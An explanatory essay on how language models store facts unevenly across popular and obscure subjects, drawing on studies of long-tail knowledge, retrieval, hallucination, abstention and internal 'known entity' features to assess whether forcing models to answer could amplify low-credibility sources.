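# Why language models know little about obscure subjects, and how requiring an answer can spread unreliable information

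## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They learn to produce text from a very large sample of human writing, and they retain the most information about the subjects people write about most. A model can describe Napoleon's campaigns in detail but contain almost nothing about a village brass band, a retired county judge or a small news website. How models handle questions about obscure subjects matters because many people now ask chatbots things they once typed into a search engine, and search engines increasingly show answers written by a model.

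In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (2025), Kai-Cheng Yang of Northeastern University and Filippo Menczer of Indiana University asked nine models to rate the credibility of thousands of news sites. They wrote that a system that gathers information for users will inevitably run into sites that models know little about, especially when people search for topics that attract misinformation. Forcing a model to summarise or respond anyway, they warned, "could inadvertently amplify lesser-known low-credibility sources".

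That is one sentence, with a "could" in it, and their audit did not measure amplification. But it compresses a longer argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. Models store little about unpopular subjects, and unpopular websites are among those subjects.
2. A model that lacks a fact often gives no sign of lacking it.
3. Made to answer anyway, it tends to produce a confident falsehood.
4. Among sources it holds nothing about, it cannot tell the weak from the strong.
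5. On questions that few publishers cover, weak sources make up a larger share of what a search can find.

*Conclusion:* systems that must answer spread weak sources further than the alternative would.

Yang and Menczer state that models lack information about unpopular sites and struggle to judge them. They also cite research on data voids, which are search terms that return few or no reliable pages. The claims that models can fail to notice their own ignorance and make errors confidently come from a wider technical literature. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test built around nonexistent concepts, treats it as well established that the rarer a concept is in the training text, the more likely a model is to make something up about it.

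The conclusion compares forcing a model to answer with "the alternative", and how hard it is to establish depends on what that alternative is. If the alternative is a refusal to answer, almost any reply that repeats a weak site's claims spreads them further, so the conclusion is easy to establish. If the alternative is an ordinary page of search results, the same weak site might have ranked third anyway, and the conclusion is much harder to establish. "Forcing" is also a broad term that can cover any arrangement in training, scoring, prompt or product that prevents or penalizes declining.

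### How facts get into a model

A language model is a very large network of simple units. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, each connection between units has an adjustable strength, called a weight. These weights make up most of the model's parameters, and pre-training is the first and longest stage of setting them.

In pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word of a text (strictly, the next token, which is a word or piece of a word). Take the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra". Given the first five words, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. If "Sydney" gets a higher probability than "Canberra", the training algorithm shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have raised the probability of "Canberra". The algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the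 actual next word. The weights come to encode the fact without anyone entering a list of capitals, because a network that encodes it predicts text better than one that doesn't.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, compare training to lossy compression. Training reduces the text to a much smaller set of numbers, and some detail is lost, as it is when a phone shrinks a photograph. They also separate knowledge from memorisation. A model knows that Paris is France's capital if it can use the fact in any wording, rather than only reproduce a particular sentence about it. *Stored knowledge* means the facts a model can produce from its parameters alone, without looking anything up.

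The compression loses more detail about rare facts than about common ones. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey of the research, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) explain that the average update a fact contributes to the model's weights is proportional to its frequency in the training text. A fact that appears a thousand times as often contributes a thousand times as much in total. Updates from more common material can also overwrite any trace of the rare fact. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes earlier work consistent with this, in which models acquired facts through many tiny updates and gradually lost them unless the text kept repeating them.

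This is why a subject's *popularity* matters, meaning how much attention it gets or how much text exists about it. A Premier League football club has thousands of match reports, while a Sunday pub team may have only a fixture list. Researchers measure popularity in several ways, which can give different results. Yang and Menczer used the Tranco list, which ranks websites by traffic. People who study training directly tend to count text instead. *LMEnt* (2025) lists measures such as the number of documents that mention a subject and how often two terms occur together. Because models learn from text, traffic is only a proxy for the amount of text about a subject. A payroll login page, for example, can have heavy traffic even though hardly anyone writes about it.

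The *long tail* is the very large number of subjects that each appear rarely, while a few others appear constantly. Book sales follow a similar pattern, with a handful of bestsellers and a vast catalogue of titles that each sell a few copies a year. Badhe and colleagues note that text on the web roughly follows a power law. In the simplest such law, the thousandth most common subject gets a thousandth as many mentions as the most common one. They include in the tail specialist expertise, poorly digitised history, languages with little written material online, and obscure people and places. *RPDR* (2026) calls a question long-tail when the frequency of its subject falls below a threshold. Where the tail begins depends on the threshold chosen, so two studies of "long-tail knowledge" may cover rather different subjects.

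### What later training and web search add

After pre-training, a model continues text. Developers then use post-training to make it answer questions. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on chosen examples, such as questions paired with good replies. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own replies, and the algorithm makes those that earn a reward from human raters or an automatic check more likely.

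Post-training changes how a model responds far more than what information it holds. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reviews research suggesting that fine-tuning may mainly teach a model to retrieve what it already learned in pre-training. Models learn new facts slowly during fine-tuning, and training a model on them can cause false answers. Gaps in a model's knowledge of obscure subjects therefore tend to remain after post-training. But post-training can teach a model to decline to answer. Badhe and colleagues argue that it sometimes pushes models to hedge or abstain on obscure questions to avoid wrong answers, which counts against the premise that models give no sign of what they lack.

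The other big addition is web access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model from a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines models with a chat window, web access and other software. Without web access, an answer about the outside world can draw only on the parameters and what the user typed. With it, the software sends a query to a search engine, fetches some pages and adds their text to the model's input alongside the question. This is called *retrieval*. Someone who asks when the local pharmacy closes today needs retrieval, because training text can't settle today's hours in advance. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) likened a system that can look things up to a student in an open-book exam, so a model working from its parameters alone is like a student in a closed-book exam.

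Retrieval mostly shifts the problem to judging the source. With the pharmacy's page in its input, the model no longer needs to have learned the closing time, but something still has to determine how much to trust the page. If the publisher is obscure, the model's parameters may contain nothing about it. The page itself can help, because it contains evidence of its reliability, such as a named author, a list of references, or an advertisement for a miracle cure. Yang and Menczer gave their models only the sites' domain names, and they acknowledge that page content and other details could improve the judgments. The premise that models cannot tell weak sources from strong ones might therefore be true when they see only a domain name but false when they see the whole page.

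### Guessing, declining and confidence

A *hallucination* is a plausible falsehood that a model states confidently. The human equivalent is a passer-by who gives you directions to a street they have never heard of.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) traces hallucination back to pre-training. The training text gives examples of fluent language but doesn't label statements as true or false. Spelling follows patterns, so spelling mistakes disappear as models grow, but some facts follow no pattern. OpenAI compares learning such facts to using a program to predict a pet's birthday from its photograph. However good the program gets, it will keep making errors, because the photograph does not contain the answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, make this argument mathematically and show that pre-training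 creates a pressure towards such errors even when every sentence in the training text is true, so cleaning up the data would not be enough to prevent them.

The obvious way to avoid a false answer is *abstention*, declining to answer or saying one does not know. A pharmacist abstains when she tells a customer she isn't sure about a drug combination and that he should ring his doctor. Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests of language models give abstention the same score as a wrong answer, so a model that guesses scores higher than one that abstains.

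*Calibration* is the agreement between how confident a model is and how often it is right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecast a 30% chance. A calibrated model can still hallucinate. Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each date a probability of 1 in 365. Those probabilities correctly reflect its lack of information, but if it then states one date as fact, it has a 364 in 365 chance of being wrong.

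The premise that models give no sign of what they don't know therefore combines two claims. The first is that a model's probabilities don't spread out over possible answers when it lacks a fact. The second is that the wording of its answer doesn't convey its uncertainty to the reader. One claim could be true of a model and the other false, and the two problems would need different remedies.

### Credible and well known are different things

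*Source credibility* is how reliable a publisher is, usually as rated by professional fact-checkers. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) reports that two of the main rating organisations, NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check, assess factual accuracy, transparency and editorial independence. A newspaper that prints corrections and discloses who owns it will tend to score better than an anonymous health site that sells the supplements it recommends.

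These ratings apply to publishers rather than individual claims, so a highly rated newspaper can still print a mistake and a poorly rated website can report a football score correctly. Obscure sources can also be credible. A parish history society may run the most reliable site about its parish, even if no fact-checker has ever looked at it. A chatbot that sends more readers there amplifies a little-known source without harming anyone. Amplification therefore causes harm only if the obscure sources that turn up on thinly covered questions are unreliable unusually often, which is why the argument needs its last premise.

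### Inventing and repeating

A chatbot can give someone a falsehood by inventing it or by repeating what somebody else published, and people often fail to distinguish the two.

The technical paper behind OpenAI's article, also called *Why language models hallucinate*, gives a clear example of a model inventing an answer. The model was asked for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

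A made-up ranking of hot dog eaters best illustrates how chatbots can repeat unreliable information. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, posted an article on his little-visited personal website ranking technology reporters by how many hot dogs they can eat. He cited a fictional contest in South Dakota and placed himself first. He says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that within 24 hours Google and ChatGPT were presenting his ranking as fact. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, Germain treats this as a newer problem than chatbots making things up. Both systems later stopped crediting him, according to Gizmodo's *You Can Hack ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything*.

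The word "hallucination" is used both for falsehoods a model makes up and for those it repeats from a source. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) applies it to a Google answer that repeated an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers. This fits the usual definition, since the output was a confident falsehood, but a person wrote the story and the system's error was to treat it as fact.

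Asking a model the same question several times helps to separate invented answers from those repeated from a source. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, a paper on measuring models' uncertainty, describes answers produced without enough knowledge as arbitrary and prone to change between attempts, as Kalai's birthday did. A claim repeated from a source is more likely to stay the same, and can sometimes be traced to a page. The check is imperfect because, as *RPDR* notes, models mix up rare facts with more popular ones, and a model that confuses an obscure novelist with a famous namesake may do so every time.

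A model spreads a source directly only when it repeats what the source says. If it invents a birthday, it misleads the reader and misdescribes the person, but no publisher gains an audience. Invention can help spread a source indirectly when the invented fact is about the source itself. For example, a model that has stored nothing about a supplement seller's website might mistake the seller for a medical charity and quote its claims as a charity's. Web access gives a model facts it would otherwise have had to guess, but also exposes it to other people's falsehoods. Without web access, ChatGPT would have had no hot-dog ranking to repeat, though it might well have made one up.

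## Popularity and how much a model stores

There is good evidence for the argument's first premise, that models store little about unpopular subjects. Since 2022, researchers have counted how often text mentions particular facts, asked models about them, and found that accuracy falls as mentions get rarer. But accuracy depends more on how often text states the particular fact than on how well known its subject is, and larger models can recall rarer facts.

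### Room for facts

The size of a fact in bits is the number of yes-or-no questions needed to pick the right value out of all the possible ones, which is log₂ n for n equally likely values. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used this measure to find out how much a network can store. They invented biographies for as many as 20 million people. A birth date could fall on any of 67,200 days (12 months of 28 days, over 200 years), so it takes 16 bits, and a university from a list of 300 takes about 8. They trained networks only on these biographies, then used the networks' accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits each must have stored.

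Allen-Zhu and Li found that language models can store about 2 bits per parameter, almost regardless of the network's shape. Morris and colleagues, cited in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026), got 3.6 bits by a different method, so the usual range is roughly 2 to 4. At 2 bits, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

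Despite this apparent capacity, much larger models fail on questions about people who have their own Wikipedia pages. How much a model stores depends on how often each fact appears in training. The networks reached 2 bits per parameter only after training on each fact about 1,000 times, in varied wordings. After 100 repetitions, they stored half as much.

Models store far fewer facts when their training data contains a lot of junk text. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed in seven parts of junk text for every part of useful text, the networks' capacity for facts they had seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Even networks that saw each fact 1,000 times amid the junk did slightly worse than networks that saw each fact 100 times without it. Adding a marker to the start of every useful passage, much like a domain name such as wikipedia.org, cut the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The networks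 learned which marker to favour from the text alone, which presumably works only for a domain that appears often.

Common features can also interfere with rare facts, because a network represents more features than it has dimensions and their representations overlap. Badhe and colleagues describe theoretical work in which frequent features get fairly clean directions of their own while rare ones share directions, so signals from the frequent features easily obscure them. Unusual names add another difficulty because the token vocabulary suits common English. A familiar word is often a single token, while an unusual surname breaks into several fragments that the network has to combine before it can attach any fact to the name. When the trace of a fact is weak, a common answer tends to replace it. The survey gives the example of a person born in eighteenth-century France, for whom "peasant"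 is a statistically safe guess whatever the person actually did.

### A small example of a cut-off

Suppose the world contained a million facts of 10 bits each, and their frequency in training text followed the simplest power law. The most common fact would appear a million times, the thousandth most common 1,000 times and the least common once. Suppose also that a model learns the most repeated facts first and stores 2 bits per parameter.

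A model with 50,000 parameters then has room for 100,000 bits, or 10,000 facts. The 10,000th most common fact appears 100 times, so the model stores every fact that appears at least 100 times and no others.

| Parameters | Facts held | Cut-off (mentions) | Share of all facts | Share of all mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 52% |
| 50,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 68% |
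| 500,000 | 100,000 | 10 | 10% | 84% |
| 5,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

The last column shows how a model can seem to store nearly every fact. If people asked about facts in proportion to how often text mentions them, the 50,000-parameter model would answer 68% of their questions while storing 1% of the facts. It would answer a much smaller share of the questions from someone who asks mostly about obscure subjects.

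Each tenfold increase in size adds the same 16 points to that column, so accuracy plotted against the logarithm of size is a straight line. Real models should do worse than the bottom rows, which are calculated as if a network could learn a fact from ten mentions, or one, as efficiently as from a thousand. Real cut-offs are also less sharp, since a model may retain a fact stated clearly in a few good places but lose a more common one.

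### Counting documents and page views

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, looked for this pattern in real training text by matching names to database entries across 2.1 terabytes. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?" they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence, assuming that a page containing both names often connects them. The count is rough, since only a third of the 300 matched documents they read contained enough to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. But it predicted accuracy better than simpler counts did. Among questions whose two names appeared together in fewer than five documents, counting mentions of just the subject or just the answer didn't predict accuracy.

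BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of trivia questions that had around ten relevant documents in its training data, and more than 55% of those that had around 10,000.

A correlation like that could arise because rare questions are harder for some other reason, so Kandpal and colleagues ran an experiment. They trained a model of 4.8 billion parameters on a large collection of web pages. They then took 100 trivia questions from each band of document counts, deleted every relevant document, and trained a second model on what was left. Accuracy dropped a lot on questions that had originally had many documents, but hardly changed on those with few, because the first model did badly on those too. This is the most direct evidence that repeating a fact in the training text causes a model to store it, although the deletions removed about 30% of the text,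 and the reduced training may explain some of the drop.

The paper's scaling estimate is less reliable. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of its size, and the paper extends that line until it reaches human accuracy. The body of the paper puts the required size at over 10¹⁸ parameters, while the introduction gives 10¹⁵ as an example. Even the smaller figure, a thousandth of the other, is more than 5,000 times the size of the largest BLOOM model tested. The estimate shows that accuracy on these questions improves slowly with size, but it is not much use as a forecast.

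In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) used a more easily obtained measure of popularity, monthly Wikipedia page views. They built PopQA, a test of 14,000 questions, by filling templates such as "Who was the director of ...?" with entries from Wikidata, a structured database linked to Wikipedia. Nearly all the improvement from larger models was on popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 15%, one with 20 billion scored 16%, and OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 scored 19%.

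Each model was also tested with retrieval, which gave it the top Wikipedia paragraph from a search. On the least popular questions, a model of 2.7 billion parameters with retrieval beat GPT-3 without it. On popular subjects, the paragraph could make answers worse. Across all questions, it turned GPT-3's answer from right to wrong in 10% of cases, usually because the retrieved text didn't contain the answer, and from wrong to right in 17%.

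This suggested a rule that Mallen and colleagues call adaptive retrieval. The system searches only when the subject's page views fall below a threshold, which they set separately for each kind of fact. The best version scored 46.5%, 5.3 points higher than any system that treated every question alike, and the approach could halve the cost of running GPT-3. The rule is sensible, but it makes the system search for the subjects its parameters store least about, so the system has the least to check the retrieved pages against. This didn't matter much in the experiment, because every page came from Wikipedia, but it might on the open web.

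### Seven tiers of obscurity

The models in those two papers are long out of date, and newer ones know much more about obscure subjects. Li, who works at Pine AI, has for years asked new models about Hackergame, an annual computer-security contest run by a Chinese university's Linux club. In May 2024, GPT-4o knew that the contest existed but invented names for its challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real challenges from the 2023 contest, and by April 2026 several models could list challenges from multiple years.

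Li turned this habit into a test, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, released in April 2026 and later revised. It has 1,400 questions, with 200 in each of seven tiers of obscurity. Of these, 557 come from Wikidata and ask mostly for facts such as the year a museum or sports club was founded. Another 345 ask for a computer scientist's field and one related detail, such as a paper or co-author. GPT-5 wrote 401 more, nearly all of them for the easier tiers. About 82% of its questions landed in the two easiest tiers however obscure Li asked it to be, as one might expect, since a model can only write questions about facts it has stored.

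Six reference models, ranging from one with half a billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, define the tiers. Each question belongs to the tier of the smallest model that answers it correctly, and the seventh tier contains questions that none of the six could answer. A model's overall score is its average accuracy across the seven tiers.

Li then compared scores with sizes for 93 open models, meaning models whose developers publish the parameters. They ranged from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The points fall close to a line:

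accuracy ≈ 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters) + a constant

A model with ten times as many parameters scores about 16 points higher. This matches the example above only by coincidence, because the figure there depends on how many facts the example assumes. Size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores. Among the closed models, whose sizes are secret, GPT-5.5 scored 83% and Claude Fable 5 scored 81%. In the seventh tier, the best models scored only 22% to 28%, and Li thinks some of that came from lucky guesses.

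A small model from 2026 reasons much better than a small model from 2023 but holds about as many obscure facts. On many tests, small models now match much larger models from a few years ago. If factual memory had improved at the same rate, models of a fixed size should have gained about 1.3 points a month. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found a gain of 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On GPQA Diamond, which mostly tests reasoning, models of a fixed size gained about 2 points a month.

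Li's explanation is that better methods can compress skills such as arithmetic or grammar, fitting more skill into the same network, but can't compress arbitrary facts. The year a bridge opened can't be inferred from anything else about the bridge, so any network has to use bits to store it. This fits the storage limits found in the laboratory experiments, though "no improvement" is slightly too strong. The margin of error extends to 0.33 points a month, or about 4 points a year, so there could still be a modest improvement, roughly what a model would gain from being 80% larger.

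Two independent researchers, Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), found in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* that the code for the test's April version set negative scores to zero, even though the paper said it didn't. This inflated small models' scores. They also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong, mostly because several people or places shared a name. Fixing both problems cut the estimated size of GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion, though they don't trust the lower estimate either. Li replied that AI agents had generated the paper, code and data in about four days, and that the paper had been released too early.

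The finding of no progress over time held up in every check Sturb and LawrenceC tried, including comparisons within each developer's own models. The revised paper drops the penalty for wrong answers, removes 89 faulty questions and gives wide ranges for the sizes of closed models. The argument about obscure subjects relies on the lack of progress over time and the line fitted to the open models, so the sizes of closed models hardly affect it.

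The test still has weaknesses. It counts a refusal as ignorance, so a cautious model can appear to store less than it does. A large share of the questions in the hard tiers are about computer scientists and founding years. Only two of the models Li used to set the line's upper end have around a trillion parameters or more. Some questions looked obscure only because the answer key was wrong. When Li corrected the answers to five of them, all five dropped from the seventh tier to the fifth, because models had already been answering them correctly.

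The tiers also can't show that models fail on unpopular subjects, because questions are classed as obscure when models fail them. Li therefore compared the results with outside measures of popularity. Across 78 of the Wikidata questions, the share of models that answered correctly closely tracked English Wikipedia page views, with a correlation of 0.77. The link was weaker for computer scientists, with citation counts and a related index together explaining only about 35% of the differences between them.

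### A famous bridge and its opening year

A subject's fame is an imperfect guide to how much a model stores about it, because text about a famous thing repeats some facts far more often than others. A well-known bridge may appear in thousands of documents that give its name but only a handful that say when it opened. In Li's test, models got names right 30% of the time for the most obscure subjects and 73% for the most prominent, while their accuracy on founding years rose only from 26% to 47%.

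How much a model stores about a subject also depends on the kind of document that mentions it. Models did better than prominence would predict on the founding years of academic journals, and worse on those of towns. Li attributes this to bibliographies, which repeatedly put a journal's name next to publication dates. A town's founding date appears in the history section of one encyclopedia page, while other text about the town covers topics such as weather, buses and football.

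Maekawa, Iso and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?*, built a test that distinguishes unpopular subjects from unpopular relations, which are kinds of fact such as "educated at" or "country". Each of their 14,837 questions has two counts from Wikipedia, one for the subject and one for the subject together with the relation. Both counts are low for the question of where the novelist Ellen Litman studied, and GPT-3.5 answered Stanford instead of the University of Pittsburgh. But models did well on frequently stated facts about obscure subjects, and were more accurate on them than the search tools. Larger models also learned some rarely stated facts about famous subjects, though accuracy on rarely stated facts still dropped a lot.

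Models may answer some questions about obscure subjects correctly by guessing. Mallen and colleagues found that accuracy on "In what country is ...?" was high even for subjects with few page views, apparently because the country can be guessed from the name. For example, a model could guess that a village called Nowa Wieś is in Poland without having stored anything about it.

The distinction matters for websites because a publisher's reliability is a relation, and thousands of pages might link to a regional news site without any of them discussing whether it corrects its mistakes. None of the tests above covers websites, so applying their results to publishers means extrapolating from people, museums and bridges. That seems reasonable, and if anything the results suggest that a model has stored less about a site's credibility than the site's popularity would imply.

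Obscurity is also different from difficulty. Anyone holding an obscure museum's leaflet can easily find the year it opened. When Kandpal and colleagues gave human annotators the relevant Wikipedia page, the annotators were most accurate on the questions with the fewest training documents. Models showed the same pattern when given the right paragraph. Without the source text, extra reasoning helps little on these questions because it can't produce a date the model hasn't stored. In Li's test, letting models reason before answering added about 2 points on average and nothing in the seventh tier.

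### Keeping one account out of two

A model can also store only part of what there is to know. Some sources say Mother Teresa was born on 26 August 1910, and others say 27 August. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,094 such disagreements to test whether models retain both versions. They started from web pages that a standard quality filter would remove from training data, looked for pairs of documents that contradicted each other on the same point, and kept a case only if independent, authoritative sources supported each version. They then asked 32 models about these cases, without web access.

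The best model, Kimi K3, gave both versions 52% of the time, gave only one 45% of the time, and failed outright 2% of the time. As models grew, one-sided answers replaced failures at least as much as complete answers did. In the Qwen3.5 family, going from 2 billion to 397 billion parameters cut outright failures from 81% to 9%. Complete answers rose from 2% to 32%, and one-sided answers from 17% to 59%.

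Which version of a story a model retains seems to depend on repetition. Pan and colleagues counted the documents on each side of every disagreement. When more documents gave the common version, outright failures were rarer and one-sided answers more frequent. When more documents gave the rarer version, complete answers were more common, by about 15 percentage points for each standard deviation. These are correlations, and the counts come from a public collection of web text rather than from any particular model's training data. Still, they fit a frequency cut-off, in which the common version appears often enough to be stored and the rare one doesn't.

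A model may have stored a version that it leaves out of its answer. Turning on reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of complete answers by 14 points, so it evidently had some second versions it wasn't giving. Leaving out the rarer version isn't always a fault, since that version may be a mistake that got copied. But a reader who gets one date, stated confidently, has no hint that sources disagree, and the date reflects how often people repeated it, which is a poor guide to whether it's true.

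The 2% failure rate suggests that the best models know nearly all the facts in the test, but this is weak evidence against the first premise because the test samples rare details from a fairly well-documented part of the world. The requirement for authoritative sources on both sides removed anything that exists only on one neglected page, and many of the subjects, such as Mother Teresa, are well known. Li's seventh tier samples subjects that are much less documented.

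### Will larger models close the gap?

There is a reasonable case that larger models will learn obscure subjects. The relationship between model size and obscure knowledge has held from 135 million parameters to 1.6 trillion without flattening. Li cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. Models of that size already exist. On this view, models failed in 2022 because they were small and briefly trained, and what happened with Hackergame will happen with one obscure subject after another.

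The case against relying on larger models starts from the same line, on which each tenfold increase in size adds the same 16 points. At any given size, the number of facts per parameter has barely changed in almost three years. Mallen and colleagues concluded that larger models can answer questions about less popular subjects, but that models of practical size don't get far into the tail of obscure ones. Collecting more text may not help much either. Kandpal and colleagues compared five large text collections and found that they covered the same trivia facts in similar proportions, so adding another collection mostly repeats what is already common.

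The two sides disagree less about the measurements than about what would count as closing the gap. For a fixed list of facts that are reasonably well documented, the optimists are probably right. The obstacle for those facts is too little repetition in the training data, more than a lack of capacity in the model, and developers could increase repetition by rewriting rare documents in many forms or showing them to the model many times. It's unclear whether they will. A commenter on Sturb and LawrenceC's post doubted that training on the very long tail would ever be worth the money, and quality filters like those Pan and colleagues used currently discard pages where some rare facts appear.

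Larger models will probably never cover all obscure subjects. Every model has some level of popularity below which it stores little, and there will always be more village bands, retired judges and small websites below that level than above it. New subjects also keep appearing. A news site that launched after a model's training finished is not mentioned in its training text, so the model would not know about the site even with a thousand times as many parameters.

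## Not knowing, and failing to notice it

The argument's second premise is that a model often gives no sign when it lacks a fact. Researchers test this by asking models about things that don't exist and by examining the numbers a network computes before it writes anything. Their results support the premise as a description of what readers see. Inside the network, however, many models compute a signal that something is missing, but it often doesn't change the answer.

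### Four ways to miss an answer

A model can fail on a question for at least four reasons:

- It never stored the fact. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, tested models on 283 song titles released after their training data ended, so the parameters could hardly contain anything about who wrote them.
- It stored the fact but doesn't recall it when asked that way. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, put 500 questions to Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, once with a common name and once with a rare alias, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F" for the same video game. The common name raised accuracy by 11 points.
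- It recalls the fact but withholds it. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, found cases where Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, replied "unsure" although the right answer, or a piece of it, was its second most probable output.
- It lacks the fact and answers as though nothing were missing. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the title of a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. Gemma 3 12B placed the "Delta Air train crash", an invented event from *PhantomBench*, in North Tarrytown, New York.

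Only the Karpathy and train-crash answers fit the premise. The other cases still matter to the larger argument, because requiring a model to answer can help only if it has learned the fact.

### Stored facts that stay out of reach

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues argue in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) that recall is now the main obstacle for the best models. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the point where the fact appears and had it finish the sentence or answer a question. To check whether it could recall the fact, they asked four questions without the text, two in the same direction as the article's wording and two in reverse. For example, a model may be able to name the club where Oasis played their first gig, but not the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

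GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Without reasoning first, such models failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. Reasoning cut the failures to 11% or 12%.

Gemini 3 Pro did worse on obscure subjects than on popular ones mostly because it failed to recall facts it had stored. It had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-read fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-read fifth, but it recalled only 84.6% of the stored popular facts and 63.3% of the stored rare ones. Overall, it could produce about 84% of the popular facts and 60% of the rare ones. Storing both kinds equally well would have narrowed that gap by only about three points.

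This complicates the first premise, since earlier researchers usually took a failure on a rare fact to mean that the model hadn't stored it. But the test for storage is easier than the test for recall. A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tasks, given a long stretch of helpful text first, and as known only if it passes all four questions. That inflates the overall gap between storage and recall, though it can't easily explain why models do so much worse on rare facts than on popular ones.

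Even the subjects in the least-read fifth of Wikipedia are known well enough to have an entry. Li's test covered more obscure facts, and reasoning didn't help on the hardest questions. The two findings are compatible if reasoning mainly helps a model recall what it has stored, as Calderon and colleagues found. In their tests, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of facts that models had stored but couldn't directly recall, and only 5% to 20% of those they hadn't stored. So models have probably stored the facts in a minor Wikipedia entry but have trouble recalling them, while they probably never stored facts about a village brass band.

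### When a name looks familiar

Ferrando and colleagues looked for what separates the names a model has facts about from the names it doesn't. At each token, a network's internal state is a long list of numbers. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, which rewrites this list as a combination of a few patterns, called features, many of which match something a person can recognise. They asked Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two details right and unknown if it got them all wrong. One feature was active mostly on known names of all four kinds, and another mostly on unknown ones. The unknown-name feature is active on "Michael Joordan" and on a film called "20 Angry Men".

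They then changed the features by hand. Strongly increasing the unknown-name feature made the chat version of the model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and even a question about a well-known basketball player. Increasing the known-name feature made it invent details about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it otherwise declined to discuss. The unknown-name feature also reduced attention to the name in later parts of the network, including the parts that retrieve details about it.

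Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A circuit that is on by default pushes the model to decline, saying it has too little information, and features for known names suppress that circuit. "Michael Jordan" activates these features, so the model answers "basketball", but it declines when asked about "Michael Batkin", an unknown name that doesn't activate them. When the researchers activated the known-name features artificially, the model answered that Batkin plays chess.

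The Karpathy answer seems to be a natural case of the same misfire. Karpathy's name is familiar enough to activate the known-name features, though more weakly than Jordan's does. Those features suppress the default refusal, so the model has to produce some title and gives a famous one from Karpathy's field. The model declined when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. It also declined to name one by Karpathy once the researchers suppressed the known-name features strongly enough.

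On this account, subjects with familiar names may be worse cases than the most obscure ones. A wholly unfamiliar name leaves the default refusal in place, but a half-familiar name can switch it off even when the model has stored little about the subject. So can a famous name attached to a rarely stated fact, such as the opening year of a well-known bridge. A news site named with familiar newspaper words might well do the same, though these experiments didn't cover websites. A famous name can also displace a similar obscure one. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025) follows a prompt about the little-known Elon Ganor through a network's layers, and by the end the model rates "Elon Musk" as far more probable.

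It's less certain that these features cause models to decline in ordinary use. Che and Li repeated the steering experiment on 400 questions about unknown names and got the same strong effect, with declining rising from 33% to 79%. But the intervention had pushed the feature past any value it reached on ordinary questions. Setting it to a high but natural value raised declining by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. When they copied the feature's value from questions about unknown names into matched questions about known ones, declining rose by only about an eighth of the difference between the two sets, which could also be chance.

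Che and Li got better results with a broader pattern, the average difference between a model's internal states for known and unknown names. Copying this pattern carried over 89% of the difference in declining to answer in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 27% in Gemma. Removing it from Llama hardly reduced declining, so other parts of the network probably hold the same information.

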